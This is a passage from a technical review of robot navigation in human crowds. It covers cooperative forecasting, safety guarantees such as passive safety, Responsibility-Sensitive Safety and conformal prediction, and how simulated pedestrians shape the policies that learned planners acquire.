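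To estimate the joint forecast, the program draws random paths from each agent's separate forecast, groups them into combinations, and weights each combination by its value of *ψ*. The number of possibilities grows very fast with the number of people, *n*, and time steps, *T*. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman (2017) estimated that covering them takes on the order of 2 to the power 2*nT* samples, or about 10³⁰ for five people and ten steps.

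Trautman first tried the method on recorded crowds outside a university building in Zurich. In ten scenes, each planner had the same start and goal as a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. The IGP paths averaged 370 pixels in length, close to the pedestrians' 378. A planner that assumed no cooperation averaged 403 pixels, usually because it went around the crowd. Despite these detours, it came within a shoulder's width of someone in two scenes, compared with one for IGP. But the recorded pedestrian had already opened the gap that the IGP planner used, so the test shows that the planner can predict a gap but not whether people would make one for a robot.

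*Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) criticises IGP for assuming that the robot knows where everyone is going and for using a hand-chosen interaction formula that may not match how people behave. Its model learns the interaction from recorded paths instead. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) had already extended IGP to allow for several possible destinations. In a university cafeteria, a planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this extended version.

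### When a person does not give way

A joint forecast can be wrong about cooperation, so Trautman lets the data take precedence. The robot at first expects an approaching person to make room, but if she keeps walking straight ahead, the evidence eventually outweighs that expectation and the robot goes round her.

As a small example, suppose the robot can go ahead or wait, and the person can hold her course or step aside. They collide only if the robot goes ahead and she holds her course. Based on its destination alone, the robot would go ahead with a probability of 80 per cent. Based on her movements so far, the person has a 70 per cent probability of holding her course. The interaction term multiplies the probability of the colliding combination by 0.01 and leaves the other three combinations unchanged. After she has kept straight on for a while, the estimated probability that she will hold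 her course rises to 90 per cent.

| Robot | Person | Separate forecasts | With interaction term | With interaction term, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes ahead | holds course | 56% | 1% | 3% |
| goes ahead | steps aside | 24% | 54% | 28% |
| waits | holds course | 14% | 31% | 63% |
| waits | steps aside | 6% | 13% | 7% |

At first the most probable combination is that the robot goes ahead and the person steps aside, so the robot goes ahead. After the new evidence, the most probable combination is that she holds her course and the robot waits, so the override works as intended.

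The first decision is more worrying. Judging by her movements alone, the person had only a 30 per cent chance of stepping aside. If the robot goes ahead, the joint forecast raises that chance to 98 per cent, because the interaction term gives almost no probability to the outcome in which they collide. With these numbers, the robot goes ahead whenever her movements suggest more than a 20 per cent chance of stepping aside. That is reasonable if people nearly always react to an approaching robot, but if she has not seen it, 30 per cent was the better estimate.

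*Contingencies from Observations* (2021) describes the same problem for a car turning left across oncoming traffic. A planner that commits to one fixed path waits outside the junction until the other driver has passed. A planner that picks the best combination of both cars' paths is "overconfident", because it plans as if it controlled both cars and the other driver would always yield. The paper instead has the planner choose a rule for responding to the other driver, so that the car can signal its intention to turn and still stop if the other driver keeps coming. Trautman and colleagues concede that their forecast "presumably" does not describe correctly how people behave.

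The override also needs time. The cafeteria robot drove at up to 0.3 metres per second and replanned about ten times a second. If the robot is at top speed and someone walks towards it at 1.3 metres per second, they close the last two metres between them in 1.25 seconds, enough time to replan about twelve times. Until the person changes course, the robot cannot tell whether they will step aside late or not at all.

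IGP also doesn't learn how cooperative a particular person is, since *α* and *h* stay fixed. Trautman and Patel (2020) object to such hand-set parameters in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*. In their view, the covariance of a person's forecast already measures *flexibility*, the willingness to depart from an intended path, and further parameters distort it. But the covariance can also be large because the robot has barely seen the person, whether or not she is willing to move.

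Estimating willingness directly may be safer. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), the robot continually estimates whether the person is acting as a leader or a follower, and forecasts how its own next moves might change that role.

### Density and waiting

Trautman writes that the lowest cost rises "without bound" as the number of people increases. This cannot literally happen in a real crowd, because people take up space. At most eight people of the size in the example fit side by side in a 4-metre corridor.

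The argument supports a threshold of crowd density above which the robot freezes. Three evenly spaced people leave gaps of 62.5 centimetres, and the robot just fits. Four leave gaps of 40 centimetres, and it doesn't, so the planner fails when the corridor is only half full. If people make room, the robot can get through with up to six of them abreast, but seven leave only half a metre in total, which is too little for the robot. Cooperation raises the limit considerably but doesn't remove it, so a joint planner can also get stuck.

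Not every stop is a failure. If the corridor is 13 metres long, the five people walk through it in ten seconds, and it may be more considerate for the robot to wait than to make them all shift. A planner with perfect forecasts would choose to wait if it planned far enough ahead. Waiting becomes a failure when the stream of people does not end, as in a cafeteria at lunchtime, or when the robot holds up others by standing still.

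*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) similarly distinguishes waiting from classical freezing, in which the robot has no collision-free path at the current moment. In dense simulated crowds, the planner's forecasts of where people will be cover much of the floor, so the robot waits for the space to clear. The comparison planner, which avoided people only where they currently stood, did not wait in this way. Its success rate fell from 78 per cent in sparse crowds to 18 per cent in dense ones, mostly because it hit people.

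### Planning as a game

Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation*, object that joint models treat the robot and the pedestrians as if they shared one objective. In the paper's model, each agent has its own objective. An agent's *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over the paths it might take. The agents are in a *Nash equilibrium* when none of them can do better by changing only its own strategy.

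Agent *i* chooses its strategy *pᵢ* to minimise

*Jᵢ* = Σ E[*r*(*sᵢ*, *sⱼ*)] + *D*(*pᵢ* ‖ *pᵢ*′)

The sum adds up agent *i*'s expected collision risk *r* with each other agent *j*, where the paths *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are drawn from the two agents' strategies. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *pᵢ* has moved from *pᵢ*′, the strategy agent *i* would follow if no other agents were there. Each agent therefore balances avoiding collisions against keeping to its original plans.

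For fixed strategies of the others, the best reply has a simple form:

*pᵢ*(*s*) ∝ *pᵢ*′(*s*) exp(−Σ E[*r*(*s*, *sⱼ*)])

The robot computes this for each agent in turn, including itself, and repeats the round until the strategies stop changing. Sun and colleagues prove that the process converges to a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that the total expected collision risk falls by at least the sum of all the divergences, so the agents change their plans only when doing so lowers that risk.

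In the example with the robot and the person, suppose the risk is 5 if the robot goes ahead while she holds her course, and 0 otherwise. After the first update, the robot goes ahead with a probability of only 11 per cent. But the person's best reply to such a cautious robot is still to step aside some of the time, which makes the robot more likely to go ahead, which in turn makes her more likely to step aside. At the equilibrium, the robot goes ahead with a probability of 76 per cent and she steps aside with a probability of 95 per cent. If her movements instead suggest a 90 per cent chance that she will hold her course, the same procedure ends with the robot waiting with a probability of 95 per cent.

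These results are close to those of the joint forecast because the agents behave much as if they shared an objective. When one agent changes its strategy, its own cost changes by exactly as much as the sum of all pairwise risks and all divergences. The planner's main advantage over IGP is that it keeps a whole distribution of possible reactions, whereas IGP acts on the single most probable combination. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their robot still assumes people will cooperate, and they rely on frequent replanning to correct it when people don't.

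Some of that gain disappears when the robot moves, because it follows the average of the paths in its strategy. If passing left and passing right are equally probable, the average path leads straight at the person. An exactly symmetric meeting would produce this even split, although random sampling will usually make one side more probable.

The method found a plan for four agents in 11 milliseconds, while ALGAMES, a general-purpose game solver, took 509. The method's safety results were mixed. In 33 scenes with recorded pedestrians, it hit one person and never froze, while ORCA hit 15 and froze once. These scenes are a weak test of freezing, because Sun and colleagues counted a run as frozen if the robot had not arrived after 60 seconds or had run into a fixed obstacle, and even a planner that ignored pedestrians had one such run. Among five simulated pedestrians crossing a small circle,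 their planner collided in 18 of 100 trials. ORCA took about two seconds longer to reach the goal but had no collisions, though the simulated pedestrians were also running ORCA.

Sun and colleagues also ran the planner on a four-legged robot among four to ten people, and the robot completed all ten runs without colliding or freezing. They had asked the people to treat the robot like "a walking person or dog", so some of the cooperation came from the instructions.

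## Safety guarantees when the other agents react or do not cooperate

A robot on a street cannot rely on strangers to cooperate, so an engineer who wants to guarantee safety has to decide what to assume about them. The engineer can prepare for the worst they could physically do, assume they follow certain traffic rules, or measure how they usually behave and add a safety margin.

### States in which a collision is certain

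In *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* (2004), Fraichard and Asama define *inevitable collision states* as those from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever it does next. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on planning, points out that there are far more of these states at high speed. A vehicle whose brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second needs 48 metres to stop from 100 kilometres per hour, but only half a metre from 10 kilometres per hour.

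Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, write the definition in symbols. A state is an inevitable collision state if, for every sequence of controls *u* that the robot could apply, there are a time *t* and an obstacle *i* such that

*A*(*u*, *t*) ∩ *Bᵢ*(*t*) ≠ ∅

Here *A*(*u*, *t*) is the floor area the robot would cover at time *t*, and *Bᵢ*(*t*) is the area obstacle *i* covers. To check this, a planner has to know where each obstacle will be at every future moment, which is easy for a wall but impossible for a pedestrian.

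If a planner instead rejected any state in which the people nearby could make a collision unavoidable, it would reject every state. Most people can outrun a delivery robot, so a person determined to bump into one would succeed whether it moved or stayed parked.

Looking only a few seconds ahead doesn't help much, even when the space isn't crowded. Within two seconds, a walker could reach any point in a circle of about 21 square metres, so ten people spread evenly over a 100-square-metre hall could between them reach all of it, leaving the robot nowhere to go.

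Althoff and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a probability of collision. In one simulated scene, a robot moving at half a metre per second met three oncoming objects. The computed risk was 40 per cent if the objects ignored the robot and 18 per cent if they tried to avoid it. The second figure depends on how hard the objects try, which the researchers chose rather than measured. Both figures are lower bounds, because the method counts only the most dangerous object at each moment.

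### Coming to rest before the collision

Other roboticists keep the worst-case approach but guarantee only *passive safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. The planner in *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* does this by avoiding *braking inevitable collision states*, in which the robot would hit something before it stopped, however it braked. The planner therefore has to look ahead only as far as the robot's stopping time.

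Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs one second and half a metre to stop. In that second, a person could walk 1.3 metres towards it, so the robot needs a gap of 1.8 metres in front. If the gap is smaller, the robot has to slow down.

In the corridor example from the previous section, everyone had about 13 centimetres free on either side after the five people spread out to let the robot through. A person stepping sideways at walking speed can cover that distance in a tenth of a second. The robot must be able to stop in that time, so it can keep moving past them, but at no more than 0.1 metres per second.

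Passive safety still assumes a limit on people's speed. A runner exceeds the limit of 1.3 metres per second, and a higher limit makes the robot even slower. Passive safety also doesn't stop a cyclist from riding into a stationary robot. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) uses passive safety as a fallback. The robot expects pedestrians to behave as predicted when it plans, but it makes sure it can still stop in time if they don't.

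A robot also can't brake for someone it can't see, so passive safety can be impossible when its sensors don't cover every direction. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) points out this problem and proposes *passive orientation safety*, under which the robot is responsible only for collisions within its field of vision. This works if whatever is outside that field keeps out of the robot's way, so the robot again relies on others to cooperate.

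### Never being at fault

Road traffic already divides responsibility in this way. If a car hits another from behind, the driver behind is usually to blame. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at the driving-technology company Mobileye, express such conventions mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call their model *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

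RSS has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others do not give it. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe following distance. Let *v_r* be the speed of the rear car and *v_f* that of the front car. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to react, during which it may still accelerate by up to *a*. After that it brakes by at least *b*, while the front car brakes by at most *B*. The smallest safe gap between the bumpers is

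*d* = *v_r* *ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v_r* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v_f*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms give the distance that the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the stopping distance of the front car.

Suppose both cars drive at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. While the rear car reacts, it travels 5.25 metres and speeds up to 11 metres per second. It then needs another 15.1 metres to stop, for a total of 20.4 metres. The front car stops within 6.25 metres, so the safe gap is about 14.1 metres.

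Before two cars can collide, the gap between them has to shrink to exactly *d*. At that moment the rear car still has enough room to stop, so if it reacts as the rule requires, it will not hit the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this result for the part of RSS that concerns movement along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

A car can apply the rule for following distance to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest result. In a single lane, these results cannot conflict because each one only sets an upper limit on acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if a front car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once. Similarly, a robot in a dense crowd can face ORCA constraints that no velocity satisfies.

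The choice of *B* is a compromise. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs another 1.25 metres and can hit it at about 3 metres per second. A planner that allowed for arbitrarily hard braking would treat every car in front as stationary and keep 20.4 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

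Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) allows a careful car to affect other drivers. A car that never did so could change lanes only when the gap was large enough that nobody behind had to slow down, and in heavy traffic it would wait indefinitely. This is an example of the freezing robot problem. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively.

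A car that is never at fault can still be in a collision. On a busy motorway, a car with others on all sides cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a car could guarantee it would never be in an accident only by "staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no single car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour.

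The difference is clear when two cars meet on a street with room for only one. For oncoming cars, the safe distance under RSS is the sum of both stopping distances, which is 40.8 metres with the same numbers as before and braking of 4 metres per second squared for both. If one driver is looking at a phone and never brakes, the cars collide no matter how promptly the other driver brakes. Under RSS, the driver with the phone is responsible, but the careful car is still moving when they collide, so it has not even achieved passive safety.

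RSS guarantees that there are no accidents if every road user follows its rules and stays within its limits. ORCA's guarantee has the same form, since it holds only if every robot runs the same method. RSS offers more than ORCA when others break the rules, because a car that keeps the required distance will not hit the car in front as long as that car brakes no harder than the limit and does not reverse.

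### Margins based on past errors

Pedestrians follow fewer rules than drivers, and there is no agreed limit on how suddenly they may turn. Instead of relying on such a limit, a robot can record how far its past forecasts were from where people walked and use these errors to decide how much distance to keep. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that derives a guarantee from these errors.

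Suppose the robot has recorded its forecasting error in 99 encounters. It sorts the errors by size and uses the 90th smallest as its margin. If the next encounter is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in one of the lowest 90 places, and so within the margin, is therefore 90 per cent. In general, with *n* recorded errors and a permitted failure rate *α*, the robot takes the error with rank

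*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The margin draws a tube around the forecast path, and *coverage* is the share of cases in which the person stays inside the tube. If the robot stays far enough outside it, the person can collide with the robot only by leaving the tube.

The method works for any forecaster and any distribution of errors, though a poor forecaster produces a wide margin. But the guarantee is an average over encounters, so it gives little assurance about a particular person, such as a child chasing a ball. It also requires the old and new errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent encounters drawn from the same distribution satisfy this condition.

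### When the margin changes people's behaviour

The condition may fail once the robot starts using the margin. The robot then keeps more distance and takes different paths, and people react by walking differently from the people in the recordings. This changes the errors, so the margin may no longer be the right one.

This is a *policy-induced shift*, in which an agent's own policy changes how other agents behave and so makes earlier data about them out of date. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls it endogenous distribution shift and credits the general idea to *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), which studied predictive models that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may lead drivers to take another road.

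Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same point to argue against relying on test mileage. They estimate that a self-driving car's makers would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes less than one death per billion hours. If the makers then changed the planning software, they would have to start again. A simulator does not solve the problem, because even if it predicts accidents correctly for the old software, the new software may occasionally make a strange move that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their confusion.

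The problem also affects safety data labelled by people. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, had a person watch a robot and stop it whenever it seemed unsafe. Their method uses these stops as labels to mark out a region that contains a chosen share of the robot's future unsafe states. The guarantee applies to the policy the person watched. If the robot changes its policy to avoid the region, it may become unsafe in places where nobody has seen it before.

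### A loop that settles and one that doesn't

A constructed example shows how a robot's safety margin can affect the errors it is meant to cover. Suppose that the more distance the robot keeps, the more its detours surprise people, so that with a margin of *q* metres it needs 0.4 + 0.5*q* metres for 90 per cent coverage. The robot starts without a margin, then repeatedly measures the errors and updates. Its margin goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 metres and approaches 0.8, where the margin it uses equals the margin it needs. Until then its margin is too small. At 0.4 metres, for instance, it needs 0.6.

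Now suppose that people react more strongly and the needed margin is 0.4 + 1.2*q*. The margin goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.88, 1.46 and 2.15 metres and keeps growing. At 2.15 metres, a single person in the middle of a 4-metre corridor blocks it, so the robot stops even though it measured every error correctly.

The *gain* is the amount by which the needed margin changes for each metre of change in the current one. It is 0.5 in the first example and 1.2 in the second. Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles from any starting point if the gain stays below 1. They calculate an upper limit on the gain by multiplying the sensitivity of all the agents' behaviour to the margin by the sensitivity of the margin to the recorded behaviour.

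They also smooth the updates by moving the margin only 80 or 90 per cent of the way to its new value. This can steady a margin that alternates between too large and too small. But it cannot fix the second example, because moving 80 per cent of the way only reduces the gain from 1.2 to 1.16, which is still above 1.

### Measuring again after each change

Binny and Dixit tested repeated calibration on simulated vehicles that crossed a circle. With two vehicles, only one used a margin, and its forecasts were allowed to miss in up to 15 per cent of cases. With three, all used margins, and the limit was 10 per cent. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

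| Vehicles | Margin | Missed forecasts | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | recalibrated, forecaster retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | none | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | recalibrated, forecaster retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

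The same calibration produced a margin that was much too wide with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, the margin was much too narrow, and forecasts missed four times as often as permitted. Always adding a little extra distance therefore can't fix the problem.

Recalibration brought the share of missed forecasts closer to the permitted level, which meant more misses and a narrower margin with two vehicles but fewer misses with three. With three vehicles, recalibration raised the success rate only when Binny and Dixit also retrained the forecaster. Without retraining, the margins also started to change again after the fourth round. Binny and Dixit conclude that the value the margins had seemed to settle on was unstable.

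*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates the robot's safety margin before the robot moves. The robot makes a plan, simulates how pedestrians would react to it, calculates a margin from the simulated errors, and plans again. Among ten simulated pedestrians, average coverage was 93 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a fixed margin calculated from crowds without a robot. But both exceeded the guaranteed minimum of 75 per cent, and the robot succeeded in 99 of 100 runs with the fixed margin and 98 with recalibration.

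The test also made recalibration easy. ORCA controlled both the pedestrians in the test and the simulated pedestrians in the robot's planner, so the robot had a nearly correct model of their behaviour. Huang and colleagues expect real people to require more rounds of planning and simulation.

The guarantee against collisions is weak in a crowd because it adds up the permitted failure rate of 5 per cent for every person at every time step. For ten people and five steps the total is 250 per cent, and a limit above 100 per cent rules nothing out. To bring the total down to 5 per cent, the robot would have to limit each failure rate to 0.1 per cent, which takes at least 999 recorded errors for each step and produces much wider margins.

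### Keeping the guarantee during the updates

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want the guarantee to hold in every round, including those before the margin settles. Their robot starts with a very wide margin and allows for people's reaction each time it changes it. If the current margin is *r* and the measured errors call for a margin of *q*, the new margin *r*′ must satisfy

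*r*′ ≥ *q* + *κ*|*r*′ − *r*|

where *κ* is an upper limit on the size of the gain. When the margin is shrinking, the smallest solution is (*q* + *κr*)/(1 + *κ*).

Suppose that people deviate more from the forecast when the robot comes closer, so that at a margin of *r* metres the robot needs a margin of 1.2 − 0.5*r*. At 2 metres, it measures errors that require a margin of only 0.2 metres. If it adopts that margin, it comes much closer to people, who then deviate more, and it needs 1.1 metres. With *κ* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.8 metres, which is the margin the robot needs at that distance.

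Something similar probably happened in their simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away from the car, more strongly the closer it came, but this reaction was deliberately left out of the car's forecasts. The target coverage was 90 per cent. With a fixed margin of about 0.54 metres, coverage fell to near zero. It also fell to near zero in the early rounds when the car recalculated its margin without allowing for the reaction, and recovered only once the margin had settled. When the car did allow for the reaction, coverage stayed at the target while the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres.

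Coverage can be low even if the car hits few pedestrians, because a pedestrian who steps away from the car may leave the predicted tube on the safe side. But the car can no longer rely on the tube, and a pedestrian who stepped toward the car would be in danger.

In a second simulation, a small drone flew among five others. Its margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre within five rounds, and it made more progress towards its goal than with a fixed margin of 1.31 metres. None of the methods led to a collision, even those that ignored the other drones' reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned their policies together and all tried to avoid collisions, so their behaviour hardly changed when the margin did. The proof that the margin settles requires *κ* to be below one third. Here *κ* was 0.6, so the margin settled without that guarantee.

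Allowing for people's reactions brings back a worst-case assumption, because calculating *κ* requires a limit on how far a small change in the robot's plan can shift a person's path. The limit that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive grows so quickly with the length of the forecast that they suggest estimating it from data instead. In a corridor, there may be no useful limit. If the robot moves a few centimetres to one side, an approaching person may pass on the left instead of the right, which can shift their path by more than a metre.

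## What simulated crowds show and what they hide

A robot that learned to avoid people by trial and error would hit many of them while learning, so researchers train and test most learned navigation policies among simulated pedestrians. These pedestrians react to the robot however their programmers decided, and the policy adapts to those reactions.

### Learning by trial and error

Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained 27 robot policies by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards. The robot earned 1 point for reaching its goal, lost 0.25 for hitting someone, and lost a little for coming within 20 centimetres of anyone. Later points counted for less, which favoured quick routes. A neural network learned to estimate the total future reward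 from each situation, and every quarter of a second the robot chose the velocity expected to bring the most reward. Each policy first imitated 3,000 demonstration runs, then practised for 10,000 more runs.

A common exercise is *circle crossing*. The robot and the pedestrians start around the edge of a circle and all head for the opposite side, so they meet in the middle. A run fails if the robot hits someone or runs out of time. Researchers usually treat timeouts as a sign of freezing.

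### Two rules for simulated pedestrians

Most simulated pedestrians follow either ORCA or the *social force model*, which treats a walker as a particle under several forces. Its main terms are

*m* d*v*/d*t* = *m*(*w* − *v*)/*τ* + Σ *A* exp((*r* − *d*)/*B*) *n*

The first term on the right pulls the walker's velocity *v* towards the preferred velocity *w*, and a smaller *τ* makes the change faster. Every other person adds a push in the direction *n*, straight away from them. The distance between the two people's centres is *d*, the sum of their radii is *r*, and the strength of the push when they touch is *A*. The push shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every additional *B* metres of distance. Van Der Meer and colleagues also include a sideways push and friction on contact.

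Before contact, the push depends only on distance. Someone walking away pushes as hard as someone approaching at the same distance, whereas ORCA ignores the person walking away because no collision is coming.

Van Der Meer and colleagues found that the pedestrian model used in training affected the robot's behaviour more than the one used in testing. Robots trained among social-force pedestrians were cautious and slowed down in the middle of the circle. Robots trained with a variant that limits sideways walking came closer to people and arrived sooner. Those trained with ORCA moved more jerkily, especially in dense crowds. The best type of policy, a network called SARL that learns how much attention to give each neighbour, succeeded almost every time under all three models, with up to 25 pedestrians. But the pedestrians in these tests could see the robot and make room for it. Every failure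 of a learned policy was a timeout.

### Whether simulated people can see the robot

A programmer can make simulated pedestrians avoid the robot or ignore it. Roboticists call the robot *visible* in the first case and *invisible* in the second.

A robot visible to the simulated pedestrians can learn to exploit them. Given enough time, ORCA pedestrians do nearly all the avoiding when the robot does none. A robot that drives straight at them rarely hits any and reaches its goal sooner, so training rewards it for pushing through. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) gives this as the reason for training with an invisible robot. Van Der Meer and colleagues also kept the robot invisible during training, but a robot trained this way never learns that people make room.

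*Learning When to Adapt* measured both effects with 20 ORCA pedestrians in a space 12 metres square. The naive policy had been trained in crowds where everyone reacted to the robot, and the conservative policy in crowds where nobody did. The comparison also included a robot running ORCA and another running the Nash equilibrium planner of Sun and colleagues. Each planner was run 1,250 times in each crowd.

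| Planner | Crowd | Success | Collision | Timeout | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | nobody reacts | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.0% | 11.6 m |
| Conservative | nobody reacts | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 16.5 m |
| ORCA | nobody reacts | 66.4% | 29.2% | 4.4% | 15.0 m |
| Nash equilibrium | nobody reacts | 23.0% | 76.0% | 1.0% | 16.6 m |
| Naive | everyone reacts | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 10.7 m |
| Conservative | everyone reacts | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2 m |
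| ORCA | everyone reacts | 93.1% | 0.7% | 6.2% | 15.4 m |
| Nash equilibrium | everyone reacts | 86.8% | 2.4% | 10.8% | 17.8 m |

The naive policy did very well when people cooperated but hit someone in two out of five runs when they didn't. The conservative policy was safe in both crowds, but its path was about 50 per cent longer than the naive policy's when everyone reacted. It was overcautious in taking detours, so a timeout rate alone would not have shown the problem. Sun and colleagues' planner did worst when nobody cooperated.

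Two papers take approaches between these extremes. *Exploring Social Motion Latent Space and Human Awareness for Effective Robot Navigation* (2023) makes a random number of pedestrians aware of the robot in each training environment. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (2024) computes every pedestrian's next step twice, once with a force from the robot and once without. The distance between the two positions measures how far the robot displaces that pedestrian, and the reward includes this distance.

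### People who react some of the time

In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated pedestrian a different probability of responding to the robot. Pedestrians can respond only while the robot is within their field of view and range, and a filter stops them from switching between responding and not responding at every step. Those who respond include the robot in the ORCA calculation, while the rest avoid only other pedestrians.

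The policy receives the pedestrians' positions relative to the robot, but not their velocities or who is responding, so it has to infer both from how the positions change. Its network is a transformer, the type used in language models, with an added memory. Training starts with an average response probability of 80 per cent, which falls in steps to zero as the robot's success rate improves.

Shen and colleagues compared H2INT with ORCA, the social force model and four learned policies, in 500 runs per setting. With 20 pedestrians and an average response probability of 70 per cent, H2INT succeeded in 99 per cent of runs and ORCA in 97 per cent. When the response probability was 30 per cent, H2INT still succeeded in 94 per cent of runs, while ORCA fell to 78 per cent and the best of the other learned policies, AIG-GST, reached 82 per cent. H2INT's remaining runs all ended in collisions.

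The differences were larger with 30 pedestrians who never responded. H2INT succeeded in 88 per cent of these runs and collided in 12 per cent. AIG-GST succeeded in 70 per cent and collided in 28 per cent. ORCA succeeded in 43 per cent, collided in 49 per cent and timed out in 8 per cent. H2INT had trained only on circle crossing, but its success rates in three new layouts ranged from 91 to 99 per cent.

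The baseline figures need some caution. DS-RNN, a learned policy, has identical results on all six measures at average response probabilities of 50 per cent and zero, which looks like a copying error.

Shen and colleagues also ran H2INT on a robot with a laser scanner in an indoor exhibition venue. They show one run, in which the robot reached its goal without hitting any of the people walking there. They report no success rate for the physical robot.

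### Estimating who will react

The method in *Learning When to Adapt*, reactivity-conditioned residual adaptation, makes the estimate explicit. It starts with the conservative policy and freezes its parameters *θ*₀. Training in crowds where everyone reacts then produces a small correction Δ*θ*, and the robot runs with the parameters

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *κ*Δ*θ*

At *κ* = 0 the robot is fully conservative, and at *κ* = 1 it applies the whole correction. A second network watches about two seconds of movement and estimates the probability that each pedestrian is reacting to the robot. With the neutral setting, *κ* is a weighted average of these probabilities. A person at distance *d*, up to 5 metres, and at an angle *ψ* from the robot's heading gets the weight

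(1 − *d*/5) cos(*ψ*/2)

Suppose someone 1 metre straight ahead has a 10 per cent probability of reacting and someone 4 metres straight ahead has a 90 per cent probability. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so *κ* is 0.26 and the robot stays cautious. A plain average would be 0.5.

Three of the test crowds mixed people who reacted with people who didn't: at random, in separate clusters, or with individuals switching during the run. Averaged over these three crowds, the results were:

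| Policy | Success | Collision | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 82.4% | 17.6% | 11.2 m |
| Conservative | 98.2% | 1.8% | 16.1 m |
| Trained in all kinds of crowd, no estimate | 97.1% | 2.8% | 14.6 m |
| With estimate and correction | 95.1% | 4.9% | 13.6 m |

The adaptive robot took shorter paths than the conservative one but collided more than twice as often. It also collided more often than the policy that had simply trained in all kinds of crowds. The estimate helped more in uniform crowds. When nobody reacted, the adaptive robot succeeded in 95.5 per cent of runs, compared with 91.9 per cent for the policy with varied training. When everyone reacted, its path was 11.0 metres long instead of 13.9.

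The estimator was right 84.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.2 per cent for an older Bayesian method. In crowds where nobody reacted, it wrongly predicted a reaction in 12.6 per cent of its judgements, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. Acting on the estimates also changed the situations the robot met (a policy-induced shift), and the first version of the estimator was only 77.3 per cent accurate in them. Three rounds of retraining on these situations raised its accuracy to 84.8 per cent.

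In the physical trials, a wheeled robot drove past three virtual pedestrians, one of whom ignored it, to reach a target 5 metres away. The adaptive policy succeeded in all 30 runs and the naive policy in 23. The adaptive robot's path was 26 per cent shorter than the conservative one's. But the researchers told the robot which pedestrians would react, so these trials tested the correction without the estimator. They also gave the robot this information in demonstrations with real people, whom they had instructed either to yield or to keep walking.

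### When stopping causes collisions

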